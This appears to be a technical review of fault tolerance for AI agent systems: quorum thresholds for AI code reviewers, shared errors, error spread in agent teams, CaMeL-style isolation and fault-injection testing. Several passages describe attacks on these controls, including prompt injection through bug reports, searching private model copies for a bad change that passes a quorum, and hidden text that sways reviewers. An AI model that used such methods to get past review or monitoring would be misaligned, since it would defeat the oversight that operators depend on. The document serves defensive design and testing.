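| Two | 240 | 0 | 0 |
| Three | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Four | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| **Released by a majority** | **0** | **24** | **80** |
| **Released by unanimity** | **0** | **24** | **0** |

Every pair of members in each of the three committees has the same overlap score, 0.16, and by the formula for correlated votes, each committee is equivalent to 3.1 independent votes. Yet under majority rule, committee A releases no bad changes and committee C releases 80. If the company requires unanimity, only committee B releases any of these bad changes.

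He and Yu therefore argue that adding a module improves fault tolerance only if it measurably reduces how often many modules endorse the same wrong decision. To set a voting threshold, the company needs the full table of how often each number of reviewers was wrong together.

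## Setting the vote threshold when sound modules can be wrong together

A table of joint failures shows how many sound reviewers may approve the same bad change. Classical quorum rules leave that number out because they allow for f modules that may do anything and assume that the rest judge correctly. He and Yu add it to the rules and work out which thresholds are then possible.

### A quorum that follows every rule and is wrong

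He and Yu begin with a request to change a deployment account from read-only to write access on part of a production system. Several AI validators examine the same request, policy and evidence. Each one logs in properly, signs its vote, answers on time and votes only once. A quorum approves the request, but the change breaches a boundary the designers meant to keep. He and Yu call this the honest quorum problem, where "honest" means only that the validators followed the voting protocol.

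Classical Byzantine fault tolerance does not cover this case because its replicas are deterministic programs, which get the right result as long as they agree on the order of requests. Some protocols also check whether a proposal is acceptable, but with a test that gives the same answer on every working replica. Nobody has such a test for whether a software change is safe, so each AI reviewer has to use its judgment, which can be wrong even when the reviewer follows the protocol correctly.

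One option is to count every such reviewer as Byzantine, as Lee and colleagues do with agents that follow the protocol but give unreliable answers. This is safe but takes many reviewers. If one reviewer may be compromised and two sound ones may approve the same bad change, f is three and the 3f + 1 rule requires ten reviewers, whereas six can be enough under He and Yu's conditions.

### Three conditions on the threshold

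A system has N modules, of which up to f are Byzantine, and a change needs q approvals to pass. Let e be the largest number of sound modules that approve the same bad change. Let u be the largest number of sound modules that fail to approve a good one, whether they refuse it, abstain or answer too late.

**Safety** means that no bad change gets through. A bad change can collect f approvals from the Byzantine modules and e mistaken ones from sound modules, so

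q > f + e.

**Agreement** means that two conflicting decisions can't both pass. This is the classical quorum rule, under which any two groups of q voters must share more than f modules:

2q − N > f.

The number e does not appear here because a sound module that misjudges a change still votes only once, so it cannot support both sides of a conflict.

**Progress** means that a good change can pass without help from the Byzantine modules, which may refuse to vote. There are at least N − f sound modules, and up to u of them may fail to approve, so

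q ≤ N − f − u.

A higher threshold makes safety easier to meet and progress harder. A whole-number threshold q can satisfy all three conditions only if N is greater than both 2f + e + u and 3f + 2u. If sound modules never err, e and u are zero, and this reduces to the familiar rule that N must be at least 3f + 1.

With a trusted voter, the company can drop the agreement condition. The five-member, three-approval committee then satisfies the other two conditions for f = 1, e = 1 and u = 1, so it can withstand one compromised reviewer plus one sound reviewer that makes a mistake in either direction.

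### Two committees of seven

Suppose the company enlarges the committee to seven reviewers, one of which may be compromised, and does without a trusted voter.

| Mistakes by sound reviewers | Safety needs | Agreement needs | Progress allows | Thresholds that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 2, u = 1 | at least 4 | at least 5 | at most 5 | 5 |
| e = 4, u = 1 | at least 6 | at least 5 | at most 5 | none |

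With e = 2, a bad change gets at most three approvals and a good one gets at least five. Five is the only threshold that meets all three conditions. If the company had a trusted voter, a threshold of four would also work. Good changes would then pass with at least one approval to spare, whereas a threshold of five blocks a bad change even if it gets one extra mistaken approval.

With e = 4, a bad change can get five approvals, and a good change can count on only five, so no threshold can block every bad change and still pass every good one. A threshold of six would be safe, but a good change could get stuck if the compromised reviewer and one mistaken reviewer both refused it. "None" therefore means that no threshold lets the committee run unattended. A company that can have a person review every stuck change could choose six.

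With an eighth reviewer, a threshold of six would work, provided that the new reviewer was never wrong together with the other four and did not add to the wrong refusals. If it ran on the same model as those four, e would rise to five. The threshold would then have to be at least seven for safety but at most six for progress. Each further copy raises both numbers by one, so adding copies never closes the gap. The company has to lower e or u instead, and lowering e from four to three is enough to make a threshold of five work.

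**Better modules** are the most direct way to do that. *PerMIT* (2026) describes a scheme where reviewers vet entries in AI agents' long-term memory. Raising the number of endorsements from 3 to 14 reduced the calculated limit on risk by a factor of 58. But the benefit of a larger quorum levelled off, and the reviewers' accuracy determined how low the limit could go.

**More diversity** is less certain to help. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models as reviewers of hardware designs written in code, using a correct and a buggy version of each of 114 circuits. A majority vote of three models from different companies was right 97.4% of the time, the same as the best single model. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) tried many ways to combine AI code reviewers, including votes, medians and learned weights, and the best combination only tied with the strongest reviewer. A committee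 that is no more accurate than its best member can still protect against that member being compromised, so these averages do not settle whether diversity helps.

**An outside check** can stop a bad change no matter how many reviewers approve it, and it is the only one of these remedies that still works when all seven reviewers make the same mistake.

### Why counting votes cannot guarantee a correct decision

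He and Yu prove that no rule based on votes alone can guarantee a correct decision, however high the threshold. For the committee, the argument runs as follows:

1. A useful rule must release some changes, so at least one record of votes satisfies it. Say the record shows seven signed approvals of a certain change.
2. The change may be safe, in which case all seven reviewers judged it correctly.
3. The change may instead let anyone log in with an empty password, and all seven reviewers may have missed this. They would then have sent exactly the same votes.
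4. The rule has only the record to go on, and the record is the same in both cases. It therefore releases the change in both.

Requiring unanimity doesn't help, since the record is already unanimous. Weights and stated confidence don't help either, because they are part of the record and could be the same in both cases.

The proof rules out a guarantee that an approved change is good, and it puts no limit on how often sound reviewers err together. But if the company knows that seven reviewers almost never approve the same bad change, their seven approvals are a good reason to release a change. The company needs evidence other than the votes to know this.

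*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a real case of unanimous error. Agarwal used AI agents to look for security holes in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Ten agents checked one reported flaw, which would have let an attacker learn about encrypted messages from how the program reacted to altered ones, and all ten confirmed it. Another agent, which had not seen the earlier discussion, compiled the library and ran three tests. Two different wrong keys produced identical results, so an attacker could learn nothing from them. The ten agents had assumed that a correctly formatted message meant the program had recovered the real key, which is not true of altered messages.

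Agents also made the opposite mistake, unanimously dismissing a real flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library, because triggering it seemed to require a 174-megabyte file. An agent with a different task then found a way to trigger it with 4.8 kilobytes. These agents were not a formal quorum, and two striking cases cannot show how often unanimous agents are wrong. But the cases do show that agreement among ten agents may rest on one shared, untested assumption.

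### What can supply the missing assurance

He and Yu name four things that could fill the gap, and a system needs at least one of them.

**A deterministic checker** is a program that always gives the right answer about a particular property. It could work out from the permission settings whether the deployment account would be able to write to production and, if so, block the change whatever the votes. It covers only what someone has managed to specify. Ordinary software tests also cover less than they may seem to. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) points out that a project's existing tests may not cover the behaviour that a change adds.

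**A trusted verifier** is a person or system outside the committee whose verdict the company accepts, such as a security engineer who approves every change to the login code. The guarantee is as reliable as the verifier. An engineer who reads the reviewers' explanations before judging the change may adopt their mistake, so it is better to judge the change first.

**Independent evidence**, such as the three tests on OpenSSL, does not depend on the reviewers' reasoning. After that failure, Agarwal made such testing mandatory before reporting a security flaw. But in later work on another encryption library, a test program meant to detect a leak detected its own calculation instead and wrongly confirmed the flaw. If a reviewer writes a test, someone else should check what it measures.

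**A measured bound on shared error** is an estimate of e. It gives only statistical assurance, but it can cover questions no program can answer, such as whether a new login design is sensible.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) deals with reviewers that silently approve bad code mainly through consensus, requiring several independent agents, possibly on different models, to all agree. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that AI review without a deterministic standard is unreliable in both directions. The impossibility proof supports the second position on guarantees. Consensus can still be enough for decisions where the company has measured the shared errors and can accept the remaining risk.

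The company can also combine the reviewers' votes with a check such as a simulator. In Mahmud's tests, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict on 219 of 228 circuit versions, and 217 of those verdicts were right. Simulating only the nine disagreements would settle them but miss the two cases where both models were wrong. A check that needs few resources should therefore run on every change, including those the reviewers approve unanimously.

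### Estimating e and u

In practice, the number of sound reviewers who approve a bad change can sometimes exceed e. The company decides how often it will accept this, such as 5% of the time, and then chooses the smallest e that stays within that limit. It finds u in the same way, using the number of reviewers who fail to approve a good change.

The choice of risk can change the answer completely. Take the three hypothetical five-member committees A, B and C, whose members all had the same error rate and whose pairs all had the same overlap. With their test results at face value and no compromised reviewer, the estimates are:

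| Committee | e at 5% risk | e at 1% risk | Lowest safe threshold at 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 5 | none |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Committee B looks like the best of the three at a 5% risk limit, but it can't meet a 1% limit even with a unanimous vote, because all five members approve 2.4% of bad changes together. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), an earlier design by He and Yu, caps the correlation between any two validators, but that cap would not distinguish these three committees. The design also sensibly raises the approval threshold for riskier decisions. For payment code, the company could accept a risk of 1% or less and set the threshold to match.

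At a 5% risk, if the committee sees 200 bad changes a year, about ten could get more than e mistaken approvals. With the threshold set just above f + e, each of those ten could go live if the compromised reviewers also approved it.

He and Yu recommend using the upper end of the confidence interval for each estimate, which raises the estimated risk more when the test is small. Even if no case exceeds the chosen e, a test needs 59 bad changes to show with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 5%, 299 for 1%, and about 3,000 for 0.1%.

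He and Yu have not measured e or u for any real committee. In the first case above, they assumed e = 2 and u = 1 for a committee built on three model families. For seven copies of one model, they assumed e = 5 and u = 2, which no threshold can satisfy. As of early December 2026, no later study appears to have published measured values, though two come close.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 29 of those, so all nine gave the same wrong answer 2.9% of the time. At a permitted risk of 1%, e would be nine, and safety would require ten approvals, which a panel of nine cannot supply. The right answers were the majority opinions of 100 people, who often disagreed, and Kohli warns that code review may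 give different results.

Mahmud's figures are for code but describe one reviewer at a time. Eleven of the 12 models accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy circuits. They differed far more in how many correct circuits they rejected, from 2% to 59%. For many committees, u may therefore be harder to reduce than e. If six sound reviewers each independently refused 15% of good changes, more than one would refuse the same good change 22% of the time, and u would be two at 5% risk. A committee of seven with one compromised member would then have no workable threshold without a trusted voter, even if e were zero. Mahmud has released all the responses, so anyone could count how often several models accepted the same buggy circuit. With 114 circuits, that count could support a risk of 5%, but not 1%.

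His results also point to three ways an estimate can go wrong.

**Wrong labels** do more damage here than in an ordinary accuracy test. Because e depends on the rare cases in which many reviewers approve together, a few wrong labels can ruin the estimate. Six of the original 120 "buggy" circuits had no real bug and had failed their tests only because of simulator quirks. About ten of the 12 models accepted each one, and these six accounted for half of all apparent misses. Someone should check by hand every "bad" change that most reviewers approved.

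**Planted flaws** can be too easy to catch. On the same 42 circuits, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones, which were small automatic edits to correct code. A company that tests its reviewers only on such artificial flaws will probably set e too low.

Prompt changes can move e and u in opposite directions. When Mahmud asked GPT-4.1 to reason before giving its verdict, it rejected 19% of correct circuits, down from 59%, but accepted 9% of buggy ones, up from 2%. Overall accuracy rose by 16 points, so a company that looked only at accuracy would welcome the new prompt and keep its old threshold, which might no longer be safe.

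### When the estimates expire

An estimate holds only for the reviewers and the kind of work that the company tested. A committee tested on routine changes may make many more joint mistakes on a half-finished database migration. He and Yu therefore treat the estimates as a credential that expires, typically after 30 days. The company should withdraw them immediately if a model, tool or document collection changes, or if an audit finds that a bad change got through. At run time, a program checks that each request is of a kind the tests covered and passes any other request to a person.

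A model provider may update a model without telling customers. He and Yu suggest continuously running a fixed set of test cases to detect this. A contract that requires the provider to keep the same model version would also help. Monthly renewal also limits how small a risk the company can claim, since few companies could find 3,000 new bad changes every month.

When the estimates expire, He and Yu would either raise the threshold to N − f, which is six in the committee of seven, or send decisions to people. Sending them to people is safer, because a threshold of six is safe only while e is at most four, and nobody knows whether e is still that low after a model update.

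Even a fresh estimate can be misleading if an attacker picks the cases. Suppose only 1% of bad changes get more than e mistaken approvals. If the reviewers run on public models, the attacker can test bad changes on private copies, and after 300 different attempts has a 95% chance of finding at least one such change. The attacker then submits only that one to the committee, so a limit on resubmissions gives no protection.

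He and Yu propose either setting e for the worst input an attacker could construct or counting every reviewer the attacker could influence as Byzantine. Both are hard to do. Nobody can test every possible input, and if hidden text can sway three reviewers, f is three and a committee without a trusted voter needs at least ten members. Text that sways every model that reads it defeats a committee of any size. *The End of Code Review* is confident in consensus but concedes that no defence fully solves this problem. Against such an attacker, the company needs a check that text cannot influence, such as the program that works out which accounts could write to production.

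## Containing faults when modules do different jobs

Voting can protect the review committee but not the agents that produce the change, because each agent does a different job and has no peers to outvote it. Suppose one agent retrieves a bug report and the relevant files, another plans a fix, a third writes it, and a fourth installs it once the committee approves. If the first agent retrieves the wrong bug report, the others may still produce a sound fix for the wrong problem, and the committee could approve it unanimously because the code is correct.

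Small error rates add up along a chain. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, all of them succeed

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%

of the time. If three modules carry out each step independently and the majority decides, a step fails only about 0.03% of the time, and the whole chain succeeds 99.4% of the time. The company could also run the whole chain three times and vote on the final results. That takes the same 60 calls but succeeds only 91% of the time, because one mistake anywhere spoils an entire run.

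Shared errors reduce the benefit here too. If three in ten errors at each step have a cause that all three modules share, voting at every step gives 94% instead of 99.4%. Elina (2026), in *Maat*, adds that the steps of a real chain also depend on one another, because later agents reuse earlier output and can turn a small error into a larger one.

### Voting between stages

Lala and Harper vote at several stages because a single vote at the end can fail even when most of the parts work. Suppose an aircraft has three sensors, each with its own computer, and sensor 1 and computer 2 are broken. If the system votes only on the computers' outputs, two of the three are wrong, computer 1's because it received a wrong reading and computer 2's because it is broken. If the system first votes on the sensor readings, all three computers start from a correct value, so only computer 2 gives a wrong output,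 and the next vote removes it.

The software company can add voting steps between some of its agents. Three retrievers could each list the relevant files, and a small program could pass on every file that appears on at least two of the lists. The plans from three planners are harder to combine, since two good plans may have little in common.

### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting at every step of a very long chain. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models working alone could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, which takes at most 63 moves,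 but failed almost every time with more.

Each call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, covered a single move. Given the strategy, the current position and the previous move, the model returned the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then passed that answer on. The system completed all the moves without an error.

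Suppose the model is right with probability p and otherwise always makes the same mistake. An answer that has to lead by k votes is then right with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

For a model that is wrong 1% of the time, requiring a three-vote lead gives a 34% chance of completing the puzzle without an error, and requiring a four-vote lead raises this to 99%. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs few extra votes per step.

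Voting on larger pieces of work is far less efficient. If one call had to make 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy each, it would get them all right about once in 23,000 attempts, and two answers would rarely match.

Some positions were much harder for the model than others, for no apparent reason, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues discarded any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (pieces of words), and asked again. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Long answers were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. But the two filters reduced the number of moves on which the first two answers were both wrong, and on those moves the vote could choose a wrong answer.

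The experiment shows that voting can remove a model's occasional errors. It did not test a compromised module. All the votes came from one model, so the voting offers no protection against a flaw planted in that model.

### Which tasks can be split this way

The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. The position of the disks contains all the information the next call needs. Each step has one right answer that a program can compare exactly, and the model gives it more often than any wrong one.

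Trying a step several times must also be harmless. Three modules can each propose a payment, but the system must pay only once, after the vote.

Some software work meets these conditions. To rename a function in 400 files, the company could have three agents edit each file independently and accept any edit that two of them agree on. Designing a new login system does not, because nobody knows the steps in advance and good designs differ. Meyerson and colleagues have begun to let agents vote on how to divide a task, and report promising results in multiplying large numbers. They leave open which important problems people can break into such small steps.

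A task with a fixed order of steps does not necessarily benefit from a team. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that every kind of team tested did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent at crafting objects in a Minecraft-like game. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and crafted the object. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting job was necessary. These teams divided the work by role and spent much of their computing budget on messages. Meyerson's system instead divided the work by step, passed on the complete position each time, and voted.

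### How errors spread through a team

Kim and colleagues compared five ways of organising agents across 260 configurations. They used six sets of tasks, including web research, financial analysis and software repair, and nine models from three companies. All configurations had the same tools and matched computing budgets.

| Layout | Tasks solved | Error amplification in the work records |
|---|---|---|
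| One agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Separate agents, outputs joined without comparison | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Agents debating as equals | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Agents under an orchestrator | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Orchestrator plus direct links between agents | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, based on the separate agents' work records, of how much extra work their coordination failures caused. By the average success rates, separate agents failed only about 1.2 times as often as one agent, and the other teams failed about as often as one agent. Once Kim and colleagues took other differences between the layouts into account, error amplification no longer predicted performance.

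The separate agents also don't show what happens with sealed votes, because a program joined their outputs without voting on them or comparing them. A mistake by one agent therefore went straight into the result. An orchestrator that checked the agents' work reduced some errors. Agents overlooked facts they had already established in 24.1% of cases when they worked separately and in 8.3% under an orchestrator. Adding direct links between the agents raised the rate of misunderstandings and conflicts over tasks from 1.8% of cases under the orchestrator alone to 12.4%.

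Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, studied spread more directly by planting one false claim and counting the agents that came to rely on it. By the end, the claim had reached every agent in a star, where all messages pass through a central agent. It reached 98% of agents in a mesh, where they all talk to one another, 92% in a chain, and 82% in a chain with some links between neighbours at the same stage.

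Their model of this process has two main numbers. One is the chance β that an agent adopts the claim from a neighbour in a given round, and the other is the chance δ that an agent drops it again. An agent whose neighbours include m believers adopts the claim with probability

1 − (1 − β)ᵐ.

In the chain, β was 0.92, so an agent nearly always adopted the claim if one neighbour held it. In the mesh, β was only 0.37, but an agent with three neighbours that held the claim would still adopt it 75% of the time in a single round. The chance δ of an agent dropping the claim was at most 2.5% per round in any layout. Agents therefore rarely corrected the error once they had accepted it, so a builder should not count on later modules to repair it.

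Kim and colleagues found the least amplification under an orchestrator, while Xie and colleagues found the widest spread in a star. These findings about central agents seem to conflict, probably because the central agent in a star reaches every other agent. It can stop an error by checking what it receives, as in the hierarchies that Huang and colleagues found most resilient, but if it accepts the error, every other agent receives it too. A central agent should therefore get the strictest checks, and a company should test how often it passes on a planted error before relying on it.

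Xie and colleagues also tested a program that traces each claim back to its source and intervenes when an unsupported one begins to spread. It stopped the planted error from taking hold in at least 89% of runs, without changing which modules communicated with each other.

Other failures come from how people set up the team. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,642 records of work by teams of agents built with seven popular software frameworks. The teams failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks, and the paper sorted the failures into 14 types. According to Elina, the latest revision attributes 44.2% of failures to the system's design, 32.3% to agents working at cross purposes and 23.5% to poor checking of results. More votes would not fix an unclear job description, because every copy of an agent would share it.

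Many of the teams did have a checking agent, but its checks were often superficial, such as confirming that a program compiled but not that it did what the user had asked. When Cemri and colleagues added a check against the overall goal to one system, its success rate rose by 15.6%. They used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so today's failure rates are probably lower, but improving the model does not add a missing check. In a forecasting experiment from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a chain of agents gave a confident probability because none of the later agents checked whether the first had found any real evidence.

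### Checking what one module passes to the next

Where a company cannot afford three modules for a job, or cannot compare their outputs, it can put a small program at each handover between modules. The simplest kind checks the form of the data. For example, it might accept only a bug number and a list of existing files from the retriever. This blocks free text that could carry instructions, but a faulty retriever can still send the wrong bug number.

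A stricter program also checks the content against rules. In Elina's example of a sales process, one agent sets a price and the next writes the invoice. A price with a 40% discount has the correct form, but the customer's contract allows only 10%, so the program stops it. A faulty pricing agent can still give an undeserved 10% discount or make any false statement that breaks no rule.

Maat, the system Elina's company makes, applies such checks without a language model. Elina tested it in six simulated workflows, including hospital triage and insurance claims, with 6 to 15 agents each and 522 trials in all. In one insurance case, it stopped a payment of €1,310 where the contract allowed €810. But of the 94 times Maat stopped a workflow, 35 were false alarms on correct work. Another 58 were because of real defects, and one was because an agent properly reported that it could not decide.

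Faults in the checker caused every false alarm. In 22 cases it had switched to its strictest setting after problems in earlier trials and stayed there, and at that setting it overlooked information the agents had supplied. In eight, it treated a legitimate empty answer, such as a patient with no allergies, as missing data. When Elina left out the runs with false alarms, the checks raised scores by 8% to 29% in five workflows and made almost no difference in the sixth, software development. When those runs were counted as failures, the checked system did worse than the unchecked one in four of the six workflows.

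The first version of Elina's paper counted the false alarms as successes. A builder should therefore read what a new checker stops before trusting its record. Elina recommends starting the checker in a mode that only records warnings, so the company can correct the rules while work continues. The checker also needs to start fresh on each task, as the reviewers do.

### Limiting what each module may do

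A check at the handover does nothing if a module can act without going through it. Each module should therefore have only the rights its own job requires, a principle that security engineers call least privilege. For the company's chain, with a separate agent for testing, the limits might be:

| Module | Rights it needs | What it can still do if faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Read bug reports and code | Choose the wrong files or leave one out |
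| Planner | Read what the retriever sends | Plan a harmful change |
| Writer | Edit its own copy of the code | Hide a flaw in the change |
| Tester | Run the change in a closed environment | Report a pass for a test that failed |
| Installer | Install changes with three signed approvals | Delay a change, or reinstall an old approved version |

The reviewers can catch a harmful plan or a hidden flaw, unless they are all likely to miss it. A false test report is more dangerous because it can mislead all five. An ordinary program can run the tests and report the results, so the company does not need an AI module for that.

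Permissions are also coarse, because they usually control which actions a module may take but not what information goes into those actions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent that has permission to send email. An attacker can get it to put confidential data in a plausible message, and the permission system will let the message through.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the module that acts

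Anyone can file a bug report, so one may contain an instruction such as "send me the deployment key". If the planner reads it, the planner may obey. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed CaMeL (2025) to prevent this by dividing the work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan in the form of a short program. It never sees text from outside.
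2. A quarantined model reads the outside text and extracts a particular piece of information, such as an email address. It has no tools and cannot change the plan.
3. An ordinary program runs the plan. It labels every value with where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each action, a rule looks at the labels and allows or blocks the action.

Suppose the user wants to send Bob a message about a meeting. The plan fetches recent messages, has the quarantined model find Bob's address in them, and sends the message there. An attacker who has hidden an instruction in those messages can't add a step to the plan, but can get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The plan's steps then run as written, but the message goes to the attacker.

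A rule that allows messages only to trusted addresses would prevent this. It would also block Bob's real address if the quarantined model had extracted it from the same messages. The company could take the address from its staff directory or have the user confirm it, but the extra safety makes the system somewhat less convenient. When the outside text is the only source for a fact, no label can show whether the fact is true.

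CaMeL checks each action just before it happens, and Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before it starts. Their program maps every path the plan could take and looks for one that breaks a rule, such as disconnecting a computer without approval from the security team. If it finds one, it sends that path back to the privileged model, which can repair the plan. The company could use this to prove that no path in a plan reaches "install" without first going through "test" and "review". The program assumes that a loop may run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. It also checks only that the test step comes before the install step, so a faulty tester can still report a false pass.

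Both methods trust the user's request and the privileged model that turns it into a plan. If that model is faulty, it can write any plan the rules allow. The rules therefore need to cover every action that could do serious harm, even one that no sensible plan would include.

### A simple controller that can take over

Blocking an action may not be enough for a machine that must keep moving. Designers can then pair a complex module with a controller simple enough to verify. The complex module stays in charge as long as the simple controller could still prevent an accident, and the system switches to the simple controller just before it would be too late to do so.

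Suppose a car travels at 20 metres a second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. It needs 33 metres to stop, plus another 10 metres if the switch and the brakes take half a second to respond. A controller that only brakes must therefore take over when an obstacle is 43 metres ahead, whatever the AI driving module commands.

A faulty driving module can still do anything that doesn't trigger the switch, such as taking the passengers to the wrong town or, if the switch monitors only the distance ahead, steering into the next lane. If both controllers rely on the same perception unit, a fault in that unit can hide an obstacle from both. The braking controller needs its own distance sensor, and neither the driving module nor its updates should be able to change the switch.

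Lala and Harper describe how the designers of the Apollo guidance computer relied on simplicity because weight limits ruled out redundancy. The command module and lunar module could each carry only one computer. The designers used a single type of logic circuit throughout so that they could test it thoroughly, and the computers ran for more than 100,000 hours in total without a permanent failure. This hardware record doesn't show that the software was correct, but a small controller's software is also easier to check.

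The software company could use a program that restores the previous version whenever more than 2% of payments fail. A bad change could still make 1% of payments fail indefinitely, or delete customer records before the program reacts. So steps that the company cannot undo still need approval in advance.

### Agents from other organisations

All these measures assume that one company controls how every module runs. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues examine what changes when no single company does. They wrote this framework at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, for the Australian government, which published it in August. It builds on *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which argues that interaction between agents can make known failures more or less common and create new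 ones.

The framework sorts systems by how much common governance the agents have:

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Example for the software company |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation controls every agent | All the agents in the chain are its own |
| Federated governance | Several organisations agree on shared rules | A supplier's agent tests its changes |
| Open environments | No central authority | Unknown agents file public bug reports |

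Reid and colleagues use these tiers to identify who can act on each risk. Their framework draws on existing research and conversations with people in industry, and it does not measure how well particular controls work. It is most useful for finding where a company's own controls end.

If a supplier runs the testing agent, the company can still limit that agent's login and check the form of its reports. But it cannot replace the agent's model after a failure, or see whether the agent shares a memory with agents that work for other customers. The contract has to cover both matters and give the company a right to inspect the supplier's records. With public bug reports, the company may have no one to make a contract with, in which case it should give the reports only to a reader that has no tools, and have a person confirm any fact in them that could lead to a change in the payment code.

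## Testing the containment and restoring a failed module

To check that a committee behaves as its contracts, permissions and thresholds specify, the company has to break a reviewer on purpose. It needs separate tests for containment and masking, because either can fail without the other.

The containment test puts a fault into one module and checks that the state and votes of the others do not change. For the review committee, it could go like this:

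1. Run all five reviewers on a set of changes without any fault. Record what each can read, what it stores and how it votes.
2. Run the same changes again with one reviewer under the tester's control. Have it try to change, use up or log in to everything on the company's list of shared resources, and leave a unique random string wherever it can.
3. Search everything the other four can read for that string, including folder names, logs and caches. Compare their files, accounts and finishing times with those of the first run.
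4. Repeat with each of the other reviewers in the faulty role.

Votes are the weakest evidence of a leak, because a language model may vote differently from one run to the next. If a leak makes a reviewer approve a certain kind of bad change 15% of the time instead of 10%, the tester needs about 700 runs with the fault and 700 without it to have a good chance of noticing. A single copy of the random string in another reviewer's folder is enough to prove the leak. The tester can also replace the four sound reviewers with simple programs that log whatever reaches them. These programs behave the same way every time, so the tester can more easily trace a difference between two runs to a path between modules.

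The masking test replaces up to f modules with the worst possible ones and checks the system's decision. With sealed votes, the worst possible reviewer approves every bad change and refuses every good one, so the company can calculate the effect without running such a reviewer. The company takes the votes it recorded when measuring shared failures, sets all of one reviewer's votes to the wrong answer, and recounts. Under the three-approval rule, a bad change then passes if at least two of the other four reviewers approved it.

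If modules talk before they vote, the tester has to run a faulty module that argues for its answer. A weak model that answers as well as it can, like those Zheng and colleagues used, makes the test too easy. Lee and colleagues record each agent's accuracy before and after the discussion, and count the majority among the honest agents separately from that of the whole group. These figures help locate a failure. If the sound modules start out right but end up wrong, the discussion has misled them. If they stay right and the decision is still wrong, the problem is in how the system counts votes.

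The tester should also record how often the system reaches no decision. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) added one to four Byzantine agents to a group of eight honest ones. The faulty agents rarely led the group to an invalid result, but they often kept it from agreeing. Groups without faulty agents frequently failed to agree too, so the masking test needs a fault-free run for comparison. The experiment tried only one kind of attack.

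### Ways to break a reviewer

| Fault | How to inject it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted weights | Flip bits in the model's stored numbers | At most one wrong vote, and no effect on other reviewers' quotas |
| Hostile instruction | Plant it in one reviewer's private notes | At most one wrong vote, and no copy of the text elsewhere |
| Stalled reply | Hold the reply back past the deadline | The voter counts a refusal |
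| Incomplete evidence | Delete one test report from the package | A program rejects the package |
| Contradictory votes | Send "approve" to one copy of the voter and "refuse" to another | All working copies record the same result |

Lala and Harper recommend inserting faults because fault-handling code rarely runs in normal operation, so its bugs stay hidden until something breaks. The tester also has to confirm that each fault took effect, since a failed injection can be mistaken for a fault that the system tolerated. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that marks every injected fault in the record of the run.

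Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, tested the effects of corrupted weights in 6,814 runs, over 4,300 of which had a fault. In each faulty run they flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight, because the memory in modern AI chips can correct a single flipped bit. On smart-home tasks, accuracy fell only from 75.6% to 71.4%, but average output grew by 51%. Across all the tests, 96% of the extra output came from runs in which the model repeated one token until it hit its limit. If reviewers share a usage quota, a damaged one that repeats itself like this could use up the others' share.

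On average, the faults hardly changed how often agents obeyed malicious instructions hidden in text they read. But Rubey and colleagues replayed one fault that had made an agent obey such instructions, this time across a set of tasks. The attacks' success rate rose from 31% to 43% overall, and from 57% to 92% in tasks set in the chat program Slack. The damaged model completed 58% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 56% before the fault, so it would have passed a test of accuracy alone.

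*Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) presents a tool that can inject a fault at any point in a model, at any moment while it runs. Injecting faults this way requires access to the weights, which a company that rents its models does not have. Such a company can alter the models' replies instead. AgentChaos (2026), a tool by Tan, Sun and colleagues, does this with 65 fault configurations, some of which cut the share of tasks solved by up to 50 percentage points.

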